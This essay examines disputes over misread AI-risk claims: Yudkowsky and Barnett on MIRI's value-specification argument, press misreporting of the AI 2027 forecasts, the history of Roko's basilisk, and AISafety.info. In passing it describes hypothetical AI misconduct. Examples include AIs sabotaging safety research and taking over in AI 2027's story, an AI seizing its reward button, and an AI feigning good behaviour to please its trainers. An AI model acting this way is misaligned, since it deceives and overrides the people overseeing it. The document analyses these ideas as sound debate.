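Yudkowsky replied beneath Barnett's post that he had not thought since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what humans approve of. He said anyone whose close reading of his old work seemed to prove otherwise should start again. He said MIRI was "always in every instance" talking about getting something into an AI's preferences, not its predictions. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine might need ball bearings if it were possible, he argued, but improving them shouldn't make anyone more hopeful about building one. He admitted that MIRI had not expected GPT-4, and so had not phrased its explanations to be hard to misread once GPT-4 existed.

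Barnett answered that he had never made the claim Yudkowsky was rejecting, and guessed that Yudkowsky was replying to a "stock character" who stood for everyone who had made it. He had a point, since Yudkowsky spends much of the reply denying something that Barnett's post also explicitly denies. The ball bearings do address Barnett's argument, though, because if getting an AI to adopt a goal is nearly the whole problem, a good description of the goal doesn't help much.

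Bensinger conceded that the Outcome Pump's ignorance of language was built into the story, but said the argument didn't depend on it, because a pump that could hold a conversation would still need the right content in its goals. He also conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good at language so early. He said MIRI had consistently thought the main problem was aiming a superintelligence at any specific goal. He called choosing the right goal a "smaller but nontrivial additional step", so he partly agreed with Barnett.

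Barnett represented Soares's view with two quotations in his footnotes. In one, Soares said he had long thought that the "lion's share" of the problem was pointing a powerful mind at anything, and that deciding what to point it at was a much smaller part. In the other, he recalled people arguing that of course an AI could read Wikipedia, watch some humans and work out what they value, but that "the hard bit is in making it care". Both statements fit Bensinger's account. However, the first still counts deciding what to point the mind at as part of the problem, and a good deal of the 2017 talk about the broom was about that part.

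Another commenter defending MIRI tried to explain why it should be harder to give an AI the right preferences than accurate beliefs. If an AI has false beliefs, its predictions fail and training corrects the beliefs, but an AI with the wrong preferences can be just as good at astrophysics as one with the right ones. A critic objected that developers can also correct preferences by rewarding behaviour they like. The commenter answered that an AI with an unrelated goal might behave well simply because it had worked out that its programmers wanted it to, much as in Yudkowsky's account of how a paperclip maximizer could arise.

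Barnett and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in 2024, in the comments beneath the 2007 essay. Barnett said that a usable function would make the complexity of human values much less of an obstacle, because an AI could care about that function, which is simple to point to, instead of something that takes thousands of bits to describe. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can plug a function straight into an AI, because something physical has to compute it. If a person computes it by pressing a button, a powerful AI might drug the person or build a robot to take over the button. Barnett was more optimistic that people could keep control of the supervision, partly because checking work tends to be easier than doing it.

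One reader questioned how much the argument depended on complexity. If an AI's goal were picked at random, even a simple goal would be out of reach, because the chance of hitting one particular 100-bit goal is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about one in a million trillion trillion. Yudkowsky treats anything from a hundred bits to a billion as roughly the same problem. On this view, Barnett's function would remove a difficulty that was never decisive, and Yudkowsky's essay would matter less to the case for danger than he and Barnett assumed.

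Barnett had described the problem in the essay as "outer alignment". Yudkowsky called the distinction between outer and inner alignment "ahistorical and unYudkowskian", because somebody else invented it years after he wrote the essay. This objection is reasonable and applies equally to the wiki note about the paperclip maximizer, which uses those terms to report what Yudkowsky meant.

### Barnett's own warning

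Readers misunderstood Barnett as well. He put a warning at the top of his post saying that he was not accusing MIRI of thinking that AIs wouldn't understand human values, and he pleaded with readers not to let that be the one point they remembered. Barnett and Yudkowsky each added a note above their own work, and the notes agree on what MIRI thought a superintelligence would understand.

In a review of the post a year later, Barnett said he hadn't changed his mind but had been "too careless" with his language, and that people had misread him in a predictable direction. He also restated his main idea, which he said was not identical to the post. He now argued that people on LessWrong around 2015 commonly expected an AI to follow its goal rigidly to some disastrous extreme, and that current language models mostly don't do that. This is a broader claim about a community, so readers can't check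 it against a single text as they can with what Soares said about the broom.

### Telling a clarification from a revision

Four questions help distinguish clarifying an earlier statement from revising it. Did the author say the same thing before the dispute? Does the earlier text make sense only with that meaning? What did well-informed readers take it to mean? Does the later statement protect the claim from new evidence? A statement that does so isn't necessarily a revision, because some evidence may never have been relevant. But if a new reading appears only after evidence that seems to contradict the claim, readers should ask for more support.

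Earlier writing supports Yudkowsky's denial on timing. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he wrote that "raw cognitive power does not intrinsically prevent" an outcome nobody wanted, and he cited Hume then too. *The Value Learning Problem*, the Soares paper that Barnett quoted, likewise says that building a system able to understand human intentions is "not sufficient", because people must also build it to pursue those intentions.

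The same paper, *The Value Learning Problem*, supports Barnett's claim about specification. Soares warned in its abstract that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor". Yudkowsky could reply that this is consistent with what he said about MIRI's work, because a specification is what has to go into an AI's preferences. But it is hard to read the paper and conclude that MIRI thought the specification itself would be easy. Barnett's warning about his own post also holds up, since in his first reply to Yudkowsky he could already quote passages from the post where he had said the same thing.

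The old texts support each side on a different point. The Outcome Pump has no beliefs and can't misunderstand anyone, so the retelling about AI failing to understand us doesn't fit the story. Yudkowsky's remark that the example isn't literally about an AI is accurate but not very helpful, because the essay discusses genies of varying intelligence, and in a post of 25 November 2007 he linked to it while describing people who "wish to the genie of an imagined AI". Barnett's reading fits the *Fantasia* talk better than a reading in which only caring matters, because the broom follows Mickey's program exactly.

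Comments from informed readers before the dispute are harder to find. In a 2015 LessWrong discussion, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, one reader explained that Yudkowsky expected an AI to understand perfectly well that its programmers didn't want a dopamine drip: "It just won't care." That is strong evidence against the popular retelling. The evidence for Barnett comes mostly from later recollections. One reviewer of his post remembered that in 2007 "we" thought nobody could safely extract even approximate human values into a convenient form, and said that language models had changed this. Another commenter remembered MIRI's position as never having been about prediction. These recollections came during an argument about who was right, so they deserve less weight than the 2015 comment.

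The question about new evidence is the most awkward for Yudkowsky. If the essay is only about how many bits a machine's goals need, no language model could have shown it to be wrong. The broader claim, that it's hard to make a superintelligence care about those bits, can't be tested until someone has a superintelligence. Barnett suggested that the fairest reading of Yudkowsky was that the trouble would begin only in AIs far more capable than GPT-4. He then asked whether certain observations would count against that view, such as an AI that matched very capable people on long computer-based tasks, did what people intended and let them shut it down. This was a good question, because an answer would have shown how much the clarification protected Yudkowsky's view from contrary evidence. In MIRI's favour, Bensinger volunteered that he and Yudkowsky had been surprised by AI's progress in language,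 which people who only wanted to protect a theory might not have done.

The same question is easier for Barnett, whose claim is about what MIRI wrote. A clear statement from 2016 calling a usable function easy to get would refute it. His broader restatement about LessWrong is harder to refute, because he could answer almost any quotation by saying that other people thought differently.

Based on these answers, Yudkowsky's note is a clarification of the 2007 essay, with one misleading remark about AI. The later claim that MIRI only ever worried about getting an AI to care would be a revision, but Barnett said he wasn't sure anyone at MIRI had made it, and Bensinger's "smaller but nontrivial" step suggests that he hadn't.

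It is still unsettled how much MIRI meant "value specification" to cover. The 2015 paper combines two problems in one sentence about how a machine could learn what to value "and to act as its operators intended". If the term always included getting the AI to act on what it had learned, GPT-4 represents less progress on it than Barnett thinks.

It is also unclear how much MIRI's old arguments relied on AI learning language late. In 2010, someone remarked to Yudkowsky that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and he replied, "Well said." Barnett suspects that MIRI expected language ability to arrive too late to help with alignment. Bensinger objected, correctly, that expecting slow progress in language is different from thinking such progress would solve the problem. But his 2013 essay relied partly on the possibility that a seed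 AI would be too simple to understand an instruction to do what we mean. GPT-4 could understand that instruction without being a superintelligence, so this part of the essay is now weaker, though an AI that understands the instruction could still have other goals.

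## AI 2027 and its authors' correction of press reports

Yudkowsky first tried to correct the factory version of his paperclip example fifteen years after he used it. AI 2027, a scenario about superintelligence, came out in April 2025. Its authors corrected newspaper stories about their forecasts in January 2026, within weeks of the stories appearing. The newspapers had reported that an expert was delaying the end of humanity. He had moved his forecast, but by less than the stories suggested, and he was forecasting when AI would match the best human experts, not when people would die.

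### What the scenario described

AI 2027 is the work of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024. He wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. In the story, AI agents improve gradually until early 2027, when they take over nearly all the programming at OpenBrain, a fictional American company. China steals the company's model. The AIs speed up research on their own successors and go from automated programming to superintelligence in about a year. OpenBrain then finds signs that its AIs are sabotaging safety research, and a committee votes on whether to slow down.

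The story has two endings. If the committee keeps racing, the AIs take over the economy and kill almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. If it slows down, OpenBrain's AIs turn out to share human goals and people survive. In an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the group included a second ending partly because a single one might have made them look more confident than they were. He also recalled giving the particular goals the AIs have in the story a probability of only 10% or 20%, since any specific guess was likely to be wrong.

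Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027, meaning he thought there was a 50% chance it would arrive by then. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by February 2025, but moving the story by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting. Alexander admitted this on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, when the scenario came out. In *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", he wrote that the group had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's "modal prediction", the single most likely year, and because "it would be annoying to change". Other members of the team had later medians, and Lifland's was 2031. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he thought there was about an 80% chance that events would move more slowly.

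### How an unchanged forecast can seem to slip

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and spreads the other 43% thinly over later years. The most likely year, or mode, is 2027, although the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive that year. The median is the year in which the cumulative chance passes 50%. That year is 2030, because the chances add up to 47% by the end of 2029 and 57% by the end of 2030. A reporter who gave the mode one year and the median the next would report a three-year delay even though the forecast hadn't changed.

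Forecasts of new technology often have this shape, because there is a limit to how soon something can arrive but not to how late. In 2025, AGI forecasts on two public forecasting sites had the same shape, with a peak around the end of 2027 and a median in 2031.

The group added another kind of date at the end of December 2025, when it published the AI Futures Model, a computer model of how soon AI will reach various abilities. The model's inputs are uncertain, and its website showed the date that results from setting every input to its median value. This sounds like a median forecast, but the two can differ a good deal. Suppose that

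time to arrival = doublings needed × months per doubling.

The number of doublings is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 10, and each is equally likely to take 3, 4 or 12 months. Multiplying the medians gives 4 × 4 = 16 months. But the nine possible combinations give 6, 8, 12, 16, 24, 30, 40, 48 and 120 months, and their median is 24 months.

### The stories about a delay

Inc, a business magazine, published the least accurate version. Its article, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), began by saying that Kokotajlo "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". In AI 2027, nobody dies that month, and the AIs don't become superintelligent until around the end of the year. Humanity lasts until 2030 in one ending and survives in the other. The reporter may have combined the month the scenario came out with the year in its title. The article then gave 2034 as Kokotajlo's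 new date for superintelligence.

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* was more careful. It described 2027 as the "most likely year" for AI to automate coding, quoted Kokotajlo as saying "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published", and gave his current estimate of "around 2030". But it reported a delay of about three years, even though its dates for superintelligence moved from late 2027 to 2034, a delay of at least six years.

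The words about the last technology in that article's headline came from Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who disagrees with the scenario's timeline. He had said this could happen if people didn't work out how to make AI safe, but the headline left out that condition. Because the headline also mentioned an expert's "doom timeline", readers could easily have thought the quotation was Kokotajlo's.

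The story soon spread to other languages. By 6 January, Bug.hr's *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027* had told Croatian readers that Kokotajlo had predicted AI would destroy humanity by 2027 but had now changed his mind. In Turkey, TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın eski uzmanından itiraf* reported that the forecast for superintelligence had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s. Both mentioned his admission that progress was slower than in the scenario but omitted his remark that the group's timelines had already been longer than 2027. A day later the American site eWeek, in *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026), called him a "Leading AI Doomsayer" who was rethinking "the Timeline for Humanity's End".

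### What the authors corrected

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replies to the press reports. It lists articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror. It sorts the errors into three categories and also names the Washington Post when discussing them.

| Error | Outlets the authors named | What the authors changed |
|---|---|---|
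| Implying that they had been confident an AI milestone would arrive in 2027 | Guardian, Inc, Daily Mirror | They added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the foreword of AI 2027 |
| Comparing the old most likely year with the new model's date at median settings | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror | They published a history of their median forecasts |
| Presenting the dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, when they came from Lifland's settings | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror | They made Kokotajlo's settings the default |

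With the first correction, the authors were clarifying the scenario, not retreating from it, because the correction matches what they said at the time. In April 2025, Alexander asked on his blog whether the team really thought things would move so fast, and answered, "Sort of no".

They were more forgiving about the second error, calling the comparison "wrong, but tricky" because they hadn't shown their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently. The Washington Post had also compared the old most likely year with Kokotajlo's new medians, which he had tweeted. As for the third error, the website showed in its top left corner whose settings it was using, but the authors still changed the default to reduce confusion.

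A like-for-like comparison still shows a delay. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. By AGI they meant an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. If "2028" means the middle of that year, as the authors assumed for their graph, Kokotajlo's forecast moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by three and a half. The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, and a shift of that size over nine months was worth reporting. But by describing a move from 2027 to 2034, they made the delay look more than twice as long as Kokotajlo's was.

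The forecasts in the authors' own history aren't fully comparable either. It shows Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI falling from about 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in late 2020 and 2027 in December 2022. The 2070 figure is a guess based on the 30% chance he had given to human-level AI by 2040. The 2030 figure was for a "point of no return", and a forecast from 2023 was for the automation of 99% of remote jobs. The 2028 figure for April 2025 comes from Alexander's sentence about an "intelligence explosion". Lifland, who compiled the list, quoted the statement behind most of the entries, so readers can see what those forecasts referred to.

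The three categories leave out the most dramatic change, which turned a forecast about what AI can do into a date for the end of humanity. The two are different because AGI might arrive in 2027 or 2030 without killing anyone. The Independent correctly reported that the group's new model has no date for human extinction, but a reader could take this to mean that the authors had withdrawn an earlier prediction.

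### A title with a year in it

The authors caused some of the confusion. One reader asked online why they had chosen 2027 when the two main forecasters had medians of 2028 and 2031, and thought 2029 or 2030 would have been more honest. One author replied that the most likely year was a fair choice as long as it wasn't extreme and the team was open about it. The team was open about it, but the title doesn't include that explanation, and many people who discuss AI 2027 will know only its name.

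Soon after AI 2027 was published, a reviewer who liked the scenario predicted that people would later think it was too fast, and wished the authors had warned of this more visibly than in a footnote and a few other places. It would seem too fast because they tried to imagine the most plausible next step each time. This tends to leave out wars, scandals and other surprises, which delay things more often than they speed them up.

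Lifland made a related point on AXRP. If some extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the likeliest outcome will never include it. But the chance of at least one such event in two years is

1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 52%,

so a story without any would be slightly less likely than one with some. Lifland thought the team should probably have included more of them, though critics would then have complained about whichever ones it chose.

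The authors had also communicated badly before the newspapers got involved. In 2025, they paid a critic $500 for finding mistakes in the forecasting model behind the scenario. They agreed that a graph they had shared on Twitter didn't show a typical run of the model, and apologized for having updated the forecast without announcing it. A reporter who used an old number after that update would have had some excuse, since readers had no reason to look for a new one.

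Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on the group's new essay, AI 2040, which calls for delaying superintelligence until that year. The year in the title is a goal, not a forecast, but anyone who assumes that both titles are predictions could conclude that the group has pushed its forecast for superintelligence back by thirteen years.

### Fixing the source

Changing the foreword and the website helps everyone who opens AI 2027 from then on, including reporters who have never heard of the dispute, whereas a rebuttal helps only the people who find it. It also takes little effort, since the authors control both pages. The paperclip wiki's editors tried something similar, but they were renaming a phrase that other people already used in another sense, while the AI 2027 authors were only making their own forecasts harder to misread.

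The disadvantage of changing the model's website is that it no longer matches what the reporters saw. If you check the Guardian's story against it today, you will find Kokotajlo's settings where the reporter found Lifland's, and the error will look more careless than it was. The authors mostly avoided this problem by saying in their post that they made the change after the articles came out. Otherwise, critics could reasonably have accused them of rewriting the evidence.

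Fixing the source also doesn't correct articles people have already read. On 29 January, The Independent's article had no correction note, though its editors may not have had long to respond. A blog had reposted Inc's text ten days earlier, including the April 2027 claim, and that copy would stay wrong even if Inc amended the original.

The original stories also had much wider exposure than the correction. Five well-known publications carried them, and other outlets repeated them in at least two more languages. The authors' post appeared on their own blog and on LessWrong, where one reader thanked them for the clarity, "especially given the headlines". It is unclear how many newspaper readers saw the post.

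Many who did see the post would have struggled to follow it, because it uses abbreviations such as SC, for superhuman coder, and TED-AI, for top-expert-dominating AI. In another discussion on the group's blog, a reader complained that well-educated friends gave up on its work because of the acronyms. The AI Futures Project replied that it hadn't aimed the new model at as wide an audience as AI 2027, which had reached people as far from the field as US Vice President JD Vance. But the newspapers wrote about the model for an audience at least as wide as AI 2027's.

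### Later forecasts and later coverage

The authors published new forecasts in April 2026 and added a note about them at the top of the January post, so that readers would not take the January dates as current. They updated the forecasts again in August, moving their dates slightly earlier. They estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the speed in AI 2027.

The August update concentrated on programming. The forecasters wanted to know when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code, a milestone they call Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that AI already made programmers twice as fast, that the milestone would correspond to twenty times as fast, and that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months. That gain has to grow from 1 to 19, so a simple extrapolation gives

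5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months,

or roughly the spring of 2028. This can't be compared with his January median of December 2030, which was for AGI. It isn't strictly a median either, because it comes from putting median guesses into a formula.

The authors also explained in August that their forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down. Some of them had been assuming this all along, but their supplementary material had implied the opposite, so they edited it. Some of the change in the forecasts since January may therefore reflect this assumption rather than a new view of AI.

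Later coverage has been mixed. In the summer, Axios introduced AI 2027 as the group's first essay and described the stir it had caused, without presenting the new proposal as a retreat from a failed prediction. But in October, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), on the small site Auton AI News, repeated the error nine months after the authors had corrected it. It said that Kokotajlo had revised his "median AGI timeline in January 2026 from 2027 to 2034". Both years are wrong, and the word "median" makes the mistake harder to spot because it suggests that the writer had compared two medians.

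## Roko's basilisk and the correction of a story about who believed it

Roko's basilisk is a 2010 argument about an AI that punishes people who didn't help to create it. Retellings mostly changed who was said to believe the argument, whereas the newspapers that misreported AI 2027 changed the content of its forecast. One LessWrong user posted the argument, and Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject. Outsiders concluded that the site's users believed the argument and feared it. Most users seem to have rejected it, but it did frighten some readers, and Yudkowsky's reaction made the outsiders' conclusion easy to draw.

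### What Roko argued

Roko Mijic imagined that people eventually build a benevolent superintelligence. Each day of delay means deaths it could have prevented, so it would want earlier generations to have worked harder to create it. It might therefore commit itself to punishing anyone who knew what was at stake but didn't give all they could, because people who foresaw the punishment would give more. A basilisk is a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. The name fits because reading the argument would supposedly put you in danger, since the threat can only influence people who have thought of it.

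The argument needs many assumptions. You would have to be able to predict the AI's reasoning in detail. The AI would have to reconstruct you, perhaps centuries after your death, and you would have to care about a simulated copy as much as about yourself. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, as of March 2021, lists about a dozen such conditions.

The usual objection is that the AI would have no reason to carry out its threat. For an AI deciding whether to punish you,

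net benefit = (increase in the chance that you help × value of your help) − cost of punishing you.

By the time the AI exists, you have either helped create it or you haven't. Causal decision theory counts only what an action brings about, so under that theory, punishing you can't increase the help you gave and wastes resources.

Roko tried to get around this with timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's idea that a decision should take into account the other decisions it is correlated with, as well as its effects. Suppose two players each get $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets $15 and leaves the other with nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does. But if the other player is an exact copy of you who will choose as you do, the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each, so you should cooperate. Roko thought that a person who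 could predict the AI accurately would be in a similar position, because the AI's later decision to punish would be correlated with the person's earlier decision to give.

Yudkowsky had two answers to this, even assuming his own theory. First, an AI would do best if you believed its threat and it then didn't carry it out. It would have a reason to follow through only if you could tell a real threat from a bluff, and he thought nobody on Earth knew enough to do that. Second, if you ignore all such threats, the increase in the formula is again zero.

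### How one user's argument became a community's belief

Roko published his post on 23 July 2010. He mentioned that somebody at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) had had nightmares from worrying about this kind of punishment. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and, partly in capital letters, told readers not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. LessWrong's wiki page *Roko's basilisk* quotes his reply, in which he said he was banning the post so that it wouldn't cause nightmares or give superintelligences a reason to carry out threats, though he doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about them in such detail knew enough to do it. Within hours he had deleted the post and the discussion below it.

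A few months later, an anonymous editor described the affair on RationalWiki, a site that criticizes pseudoscience and fringe beliefs. According to the editor, Yudkowsky and his fellow rationalists were censoring an idea that became more likely to come true if people knew about it. "Yes they really do believe that," the editor added. The editor had attributed one user's belief to a whole group, on the evidence that Yudkowsky had deleted the post.

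The story spread from there. In July 2012, the New York Observer mentioned a rumour that a reader had suffered a nervous breakdown. A MetaFilter post, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (June 2014), described people with "serious psychological distress", in sentences that also appear on RationalWiki. On 17 July 2014, Slate published David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Auerbach wrote that "at least some of the LessWrong members do believe all of the above", meaning the ideas that make the basilisk threatening. LessWrong's editors object that nobody making this kind of claim had cited any evidence except the moderation.

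Yudkowsky explained on Reddit in August 2014 why he thought the argument failed. In a later comment there, he said he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko because he was shocked that someone who believed they had found a dangerous idea would post it publicly. On 5 October 2015, Bensinger posted a list of misconceptions to LessWrong, linked to the new wiki page and told readers that the ban was over.

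Bensinger also said that retellings had changed the argument. Many present the basilisk as a reason to donate to AI research, but he said Roko had meant it as a reason not to build the kind of AI Yudkowsky had in mind. In the original discussion, a commenter said that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, and Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob.

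This correction is fair but incomplete. Roko titled his post "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", and the trick was a way for donors to escape punishment. They would buy a lottery ticket and commit to donating any winnings. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, some version of them would win and donate. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, Roko answered "sure". He wanted a different AI design, but he also advised people on how to satisfy the one he feared. RationalWiki describes both, while LessWrong's summary of the post omits the lottery.

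### What the ban prevented

LessWrong users knew best what they thought of the basilisk, but for five years they couldn't discuss it freely on their own site. Moderators sometimes removed whole strings of comments, many of which argued against the basilisk. Roko had deleted his own posts and left. LessWrong's editors acknowledge that RationalWiki was the main source on the affair for several years.

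The ban also failed some of the readers it was meant to protect. Distressed LessWrong readers who couldn't discuss the idea there emailed RationalWiki's editors for help. The editors then added a section of reassurance to *Roko's basilisk*, including several reasons why the argument fails and advice on finding a therapist.

Yudkowsky stayed quiet because explaining the flaw in one version of a dangerous idea might help somebody repair it. In 2014 he said he was still holding back further objections for this reason. But a reader who sees only the deletion can't tell whether the moderator feared the argument or thought it was wrong and was being careful about similar ones.

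His explanation on Reddit was also easy to miss. In *Todays xkcd*, a LessWrong discussion of a web comic that had mentioned the basilisk, one user hadn't seen the explanation and suggested reposting it as a main article. Another complained that an official position "buried in comments" sounds less convincing than a well-formatted article, even a misleading one. The wiki page appeared fourteen months after Yudkowsky's August comment.

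### What the critics got right

The post distressed some readers. RationalWiki quotes a notice in which Yudkowsky said the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this would justify removing it even if everything in it was false. LessWrong's account of the deletion quotes his angry reply but not this notice. Months later, Roko wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas or come across the link that first made him think about transhumanism.

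In a 2016 survey of current and former LessWrong readers, 142 of the 1,606 people who answered said the basilisk had made them anxious. Another 189 said it had, but only because they worry about everything. Together they make up about 21%. The respondents chose to take part, so the true share could be quite different, and people can feel anxious about an argument they reject. Still, the result suggests that more than one person worried about the basilisk, but that the community as a whole was not terrified.

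Auerbach was more accurate about Yudkowsky than about the site's other users. He wrote that Yudkowsky censored the basilisk because he thought the idea was dangerous, not because he expected such an AI to exist. This is close to Yudkowsky's 2010 reply, which said Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive" to do evil things. Yudkowsky later said that Roko's scenario was obviously wrong and that he had been worried about the whole class of similar ideas. His 2010 reply is compatible with that account, since he told people to ignore blackmail and doubted that anyone knew enough to be blackmailed. But the reply didn't mention a wider class of ideas, so it was reasonable for critics to think he meant Roko's post.

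RationalWiki's editors also had a point when they wrote that LessWrong's main contributors accept most of the basilisk's premises. Roko built it from ideas that were popular on the site. But the argument also depends on two other premises, that the AI would carry out the threat and that people would give in to it, and Yudkowsky rejected both.

### Three reference pages

Someone who looks up the basilisk today will probably find one of three wikis, and they differ less than their history would suggest.

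| Page | Who took it seriously | Why Yudkowsky removed it | What Roko wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | Users "generally rejected" the argument | To avoid spreading a possible information hazard, meaning knowledge that could harm people | To show that we shouldn't build this kind of AI |
| RationalWiki (2021 copy) | "Some people", mainly on LessWrong, though not Yudkowsky | The damage to readers, in his own words | To point out a flaw in Yudkowsky's plans and offer donors a way out |
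| Wikipedia | Reports of panic were exaggerated or unimportant | A possible information hazard, and the nightmares | To argue against building it, according to Bensinger |

By 2021, RationalWiki's editors had moved far from the claim "they really do believe that". They quoted Yudkowsky putting the chance of a friendly AI torturing people in this way at about zero. But their article's introduction still presented the basilisk as a reason to support AI development financially, and readers had to continue to the history to learn that Roko wanted to change the AI's design.

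Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk* also contains both versions. The history section reports Bensinger's correction. Further down, the article compares the argument to Pascal's wager, the idea that we should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, and says the basilisk "proposes that a rational person should contribute" to creating it. The squiggle maximizer page had a similar problem, with a corrected note above an uncorrected explanation.

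### Wikipedia's rules on sources

Under Wikipedia's policies, editors should rely mainly on reliable published sources independent of the subject. They may cite a blog or forum post for its author's claims about himself, if those claims aren't unduly self-serving, but generally not for claims about other people. They also may not do original research, such as reading old comments to work out what a community believed.

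These rules favoured Auerbach's account. An editor could cite Slate for the claim that some LessWrong members believed in the basilisk. An editor could also cite Yudkowsky's Reddit comments for his own motives, but not for what other users thought. The best evidence about those users was in forum comments, many of which moderators had deleted. The press version therefore had the better source until a journalist or scholar reported the correction.

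Anyone can also edit RationalWiki, so Wikipedia's editors shouldn't cite it for this either. But an article by a journalist who relied on RationalWiki may qualify as a source. Bensinger suspected that the claim about donations spread this way. Academic work isn't entirely free of the problem. *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, a 2018 article by the anthropologist Beth Singler, lists RationalWiki's page on LessWrong among its references, along with LessWrong's own wiki and Roko's post, though she may have cited the page as part of what she was studying.

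There is a good case for the rules. Yudkowsky was defending his reputation four years after the event, and the edit history on the Alignment Forum shows that Bensinger, his colleague at MIRI, has edited LessWrong's page. If a denial by the people involved were enough, any company or sect could rewrite its own Wikipedia article by publishing one. The participants' version of this story also omits things that reflect badly on them or complicate their case, such as the notice about psychological damage. Volunteer editors can't investigate who is being honest, and if they have to wait for an independent source, they don't need to guess.

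Wikipedia's editors once wrote that, according to Yudkowsky, the basilisk had given some readers nervous breakdowns. A former Wikipedia administrator checked the three sources they cited and found that none supported this. The administrator traced the claim to the Observer's rumour about one reader, and thought the rumour had grown out of Roko's remark about nightmares. Somebody defended the sentence because Yudkowsky had never specifically denied it, though Wikipedia's policy requires whoever adds a claim to support it. But the administrator's explanation overlooked Yudkowsky's notice, which mentioned "psychological damage" to readers, so the sentence exaggerated something he had said.

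The rules haven't kept the correction out of Wikipedia. Its article on the basilisk cites LessWrong's wiki about a dozen times, as well as Bensinger's post and Yudkowsky's Reddit comment. If anything, the article now relies on the participants more than a strict reading of the policy would allow.

### Later retellings

*Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a blog post written five years after the ban ended, says it is still unclear how seriously LessWrong took the idea. According to the post, we can be sure only that Yudkowsky banned it.

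Popular articles also still rely on the ban. IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk*, online in June 2026, says that hearing the thought experiment supposedly makes you more likely to suffer, and gives this as one reason LessWrong banned it. This roughly matches what Yudkowsky wrote in 2010 but omits his later explanation. Grunge's undated *Roko's Basilisk* cites Slate for the claim that the post caused "such uproar and stress in users" that Yudkowsky deleted it. His notice supports the claim about stress, but the article then presents Roko's statement of regret as if it were only about the basilisk.

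In July 2025, the New York Times reported that Ziz LaSota had been preoccupied with the basilisk. LaSota is associated with the Zizians, a small offshoot of the rationalist community in the news because of a series of killings. The newspaper attributed the belief to a particular person and quoted her blog, which is better evidence than anyone had offered about LessWrong's users in 2014. But the fear she described differs from Roko's. She wrote that she had come to believe "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" would torture her if she kept trying to save the world, whereas Roko's AI was friendly and would punish people for not trying hard enough. LaSota's version gives some support to Yudkowsky's concern about variants of the argument, but it is weak evidence about LessWrong, which eventually banned the group.

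## AISafety.info and other question-and-answer references

AISafety.info is a website of short answers to questions about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction. Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, started the project, which is also called Stampy. Its editors try to cover all the common questions and objections, whereas the people who corrected the paperclip, AI 2027 and basilisk stories each dealt with one story. The editors' aim is broad coverage so that anyone who meets an argument that has changed in retelling can send a link instead of writing a reply.

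### How an answer gets written

Many of the questions come from the public. *All AGI safety questions welcome (especially basic ones)*, a monthly series of forum threads, invited people to ask anything, even if they hadn't searched for an answer first. The organisers then reused the questions and replies on the site. Readers who couldn't find an answer there could ask the editors to write one.

The editors keep each answer in its own Google document. Anyone who spots a mistake can click an edit button to open the document and comment or suggest new wording, but the editors decide what to change. The document may also have a "scratchpad" below the published text, where the editors discuss what to do with the answer next.

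Volunteers wrote AISafety.info's early answers, and the project later began paying writers. Its *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* offered up to five writers $2,500 a month for three months of full-time editing. "Distillation" means condensing long technical texts into short explanations. In a 2023 funding application, *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, the team said it had received about $100,000 from two funders for such fellowships. Steven Kaas led the writers, who came from a wide range of backgrounds, and Miles was to oversee quality control. The team also wanted more contact with experts, so specialist review was probably patchy at that stage.

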